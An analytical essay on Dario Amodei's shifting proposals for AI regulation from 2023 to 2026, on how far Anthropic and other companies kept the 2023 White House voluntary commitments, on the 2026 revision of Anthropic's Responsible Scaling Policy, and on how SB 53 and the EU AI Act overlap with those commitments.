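In June 2026, Amodei still placed the biological danger slightly in the future. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity", and that biological risks "may soon follow". In 2023, biology had been one of his greatest concerns, and he had named cybersecurity as a field where similar misuse might be possible. Even if no AI-assisted biological attack occurred, that would not refute his forecast, because it was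 conditional on developers failing to add safeguards.

### From mandatory tests to transparency and back

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy, in September 2023. It said that if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train more powerful models until particular safeguards were in place. The White House commitments contained no such promise. Amodei presented the RSP to governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. He described policies like it as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute, and hoped that governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules.

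By 2025 Amodei was asking for less. In a New York Times essay that June, he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard. He argued that the leading companies already published safety policies voluntarily, but that their incentives to do so might change as models became more powerful. In October he repeated in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that he preferred a federal standard, but said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

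Amodei explained this choice in a June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Disclosure, he argued, would produce evidence for better laws later. This argument is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with his July 2023 Senate testimony, in which he asked for mandatory tests within two or three years despite knowing that the science was immature. He may have changed his mind about what would work, or about what Congress would pass. The essay supports both readings, since he also wrote that transparency and similar measures "felt like all that was possible".

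In the same essay, he returned to binding rules, calling for mandatory third-party tests of models above a threshold of computing power and for a government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. He now modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. The tests would cover only cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers, a shorter list than in 2023. An accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risks.

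In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond anything he had told the Senate. He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord to "self-police" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei noted that the accord called for steps similar to one he had proposed, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but he still wanted a law.

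| | July 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main legal duty** | Pass safety tests | Publish safety protocols | Pass outside tests and assess risks |
| **Who it covers** | Developers of new, more powerful models | The largest developers | Developers of frontier models |
| **Power to block a release** | Yes | Not part of the proposal | Yes |
| **Slower AI progress** | A possible side effect | Not part of the proposal | A goal |

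Amodei's reason for distrusting purely voluntary action hardly changed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him writing in November 2026 that even if most frontier companies operated safely, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. He had made much the same point in 2023 about actors who would not behave responsibly. But he had become more open about the danger from companies like his own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which he listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say.

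Amodei also continued to use voluntary steps as trials for law. By November, Anthropic was waiting 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later ones, Stanton reported. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic's shorter wait probably reflects how long a company can manage to wait alone while its competitors carry on.

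Amodei has never supported a general halt to AI development. He called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

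### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, his reason was that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. In September he had told CBS News that it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

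Amodei had answered a similar charge a year earlier, writing that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He added that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

The exemption is the better of his two answers. Most start-ups that buy Claude would not compete with it, so Anthropic could depend on its start-up customers and still gain from rules that burdened its start-up rivals. An exemption protects both groups. The computing threshold in his June 2026 proposal would probably also exempt most of the small models that Sacks had in mind. But it would do less for a growing rival that had just crossed the threshold, and it leaves a gap in safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download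 and alter, a danger close to the one from repurposed models that Amodei described to the Senate.

Another critic, Karpf (2026), thought Amodei was asking for too little. Responding to the September essay, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* argued that the AI industry cannot be the one to restrain itself, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November outline partly answered this objection by proposing that the government be able to block the training and release of dangerous models.

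## Did the commitments change what Anthropic and the other companies did?

The companies have done much of what they promised in 2023, but nobody has shown that they did it because they had promised to. The White House set up no system for checking compliance, so outsiders have had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. On that evidence, Anthropic has kept more of the commitments than most of the other companies. Laws in California and the European Union now require Anthropic to do much of what four of the eight commitments describe, and part of what a fifth describes.

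### The first reviews

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done in the first year. All but Inflection AI replied. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the magazine found technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and spending on safety research, but fewer signs of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, or reporting to the public. The magazine quoted Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, who thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*).

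The newsletter Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* the same summer. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models, and the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, which the first commitment lists by name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

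Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for. The second complaint is more serious, because the White House text commits companies to publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic assessment. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met, and leaks and press reports did not count.

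Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, which the researchers call substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

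Anthropic earned 24 of the 30 points, distributed very unevenly:

| Commitment | Anthropic | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 17% or 23% |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | 100% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 100%, by default | 92% |
| Public reports | 100% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 50% | 55% |
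| Society's greatest challenges | 0% | 35% |

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. They differ only because of Palantir, a data analysis company. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points, but the score tables show it with all three points. The version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings still contains both figures. The average is low either way, and the choice between them changes the overall mean by less than one percentage point.

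Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. They were also the only ones credited with sharing non-public information with the government, based on agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

Anthropic lost one point on weight security because it described tools for managing access in its policy but did not specifically say that it restricted access to the weights. It lost two more because the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team or advanced privacy. It lost the other three by earning none of the points for the eighth commitment. For example, Anthropic offered courses on using Claude but did not aim them at students or workers in general.

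Some of those gaps look smaller now. In July 2026 Anthropic listed a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility, a program to train 1,000 fellows and place them with nonprofits, and "explicit per-user access validation" for its models. A new assessment would probably give Anthropic more points, though this evidence also comes only from the company's own descriptions.

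### How much the scores mean

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. This matters most for security, where companies have good reason to keep their defences private. A company could run an excellent insider threat program and still score zero because it hadn't disclosed the program publicly.

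Other choices raised scores. Companies with no audio or image models passed the watermarking commitment automatically, which gave Anthropic four points. Without them it would have 20 of 26, or 77%. The researchers also gave credit for meeting a minimum standard even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

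The scores are also a much better measure of whether a practice exists than of its quality. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI also got full marks for bounties, which seems inconsistent with Stein-Perlman's complaint a few months earlier. The company may have widened its bounty program in between, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

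Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies, and the six members took the top six places. They are also among the richest AI developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports, and all six were in the first group to sign, so the gap should not be credited to the Forum. The scoring also accounts for part of the gap. Anthropic got two of its points for belonging to the Forum, on the grounds that the Forum helps its members share information. But the members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, after the study's cut-off, so those two points look generous.

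The study's largest limit is that it has no comparison group, so it cannot separate what the companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May on the July 2023 announcement, pointed out that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release. Anthropic was, since it had spent six months on biological risks before Amodei's Senate testimony.

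The case for an effect is stronger where companies had to build something new. The Forum is one example, because its founding plan closely followed the commitments. Anthropic's bounties may be another. In 2024 the company extended its invitation-only program to universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The timing fits, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making its product hard to misuse, which gave it other reasons to pay for such reports.

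### The commitments disappear from Anthropic's website

Wang and colleagues singled out for praise a page where Anthropic listed its voluntary commitments and matched each one to what it had done. They thought every major AI company could do the same. By the time their paper came out, the page had already been the subject of an embarrassing episode.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. The deleted text included promises to share information on managing risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic left up a separate set of White House pledges on AI-generated sexual abuse images. President Trump had taken office six weeks earlier and was undoing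 much of Biden's AI policy, so the deletion looked to some like a retreat.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that it was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. No public evidence contradicts him, but it was an outside group that noticed the promises had gone.

The page is now part of Anthropic's Transparency Hub. In the version of 23 July 2026, most sections end with a list of related commitments, including the G7's code of conduct, the pledges companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the White House pledges on sexual abuse images. None of these lists includes the 2023 commitments. This doesn't show that Anthropic has withdrawn from them, because the lists only label individual practices and the page closes with a separate list of pledges. Many of the practices,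 such as outside red-teaming and bug bounties, are ones the 2023 text called for. But readers can no longer go through the eight commitments and see what Anthropic says it has done about each, which is what had earned the praise.

### The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's RSP is a harder test of whether voluntary promises last, because keeping its original promise to hold back models that lacked the required safeguards could have been very expensive. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026.

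Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

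Under the revision, Anthropic must now also publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, called the change part of a trend in which companies weaken their safety commitments as the profits at stake grow. It said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now lacked a robust commitment not to release AI that they judged highly dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomed the greater transparency but expressed concern that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

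Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. A commenter on the copy of the post at the forum LessWrong thought this made matters worse. "That's not how commitments work," the commenter wrote, arguing that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

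Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and Amodei had said since 2023 that one company's restraint could not control the rest. But the company also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before having to stop anything to keep it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

Anthropic had fallen short of the policy or loosened it in smaller ways before. In 2024 it admitted a few minor shortfalls, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to cover. Not every change loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, the power to approve the outside reviewers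 of its risk reports. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

None of this broke the White House commitments, which never included a promise to pause. But it shows that a voluntary promise can end without a breach, because the company is free to revise it.

### From the executive order to binding law

The 2023 commitments include a clause that ends them once regulation covers the same issues. Whether that has happened depends on which rules count as such regulation.

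The first candidate was Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and their red-teaming results. This overlapped with the first three commitments, but the order did not require models to pass a test or companies to offer bounties. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not extend to the commitments, as Wang and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper. Clark's statement that Anthropic still followed them came six weeks later, so the company evidently did not think Biden's order had ended them.

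Two laws have since gone further than the voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful models. Both laws apply to Anthropic.

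| 2023 commitment | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Now law for Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Publish and follow a method for assessing catastrophic risks; disclose any use of outside evaluators | Test the most powerful models adversarially | Mostly |
| Information sharing | Report serious safety incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | With governments, not with other companies |
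| Security of model weights | Publish and follow security practices for unreleased weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models | Mostly |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | No | No | No |
| Watermarking | No | Mark AI-made audio, images, video and text | Yes, in the EU |
| Public reports | Publish a report with each new frontier model | Documentation, mostly for regulators and business customers | Mostly |
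| Research on societal risks | No | No general duty to do research | No |
| Society's greatest challenges | No | No | No |

The laws are narrower than the commitments in some places. SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover bias and discrimination, which the 2023 commitments included in both testing and reporting. SB 53 also requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any, so the commitment to external red-teaming remains partly voluntary in California.

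The fifth commitment, on watermarking, left out text and so barely affected Anthropic, but the EU rule covers text. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was preparing to comply with the applicable laws by their deadlines.

Three of the eight commitments have no counterpart in either law. The last two were worded so loosely that they would be hard to turn into legal duties. But the one on bounties was the easiest of all to check, and a legislator could have copied it almost unchanged.

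The duration clause as a whole has probably not been met. One state's law and one foreign law cover about half of the issues in the commitments, and Congress has still not passed the kind of federal statute Biden had promised to pursue. If each commitment ends separately, Anthropic could argue that those on weight security and public reports have at least partly expired.

Anthropic has also separated its legally required commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other regulations, while the RSP remained voluntary. The February revision of the RSP therefore loosened only the voluntary document. A developer can also change the framework SB 53 requires, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and California's attorney general can sue if the company does not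 follow what it has published.
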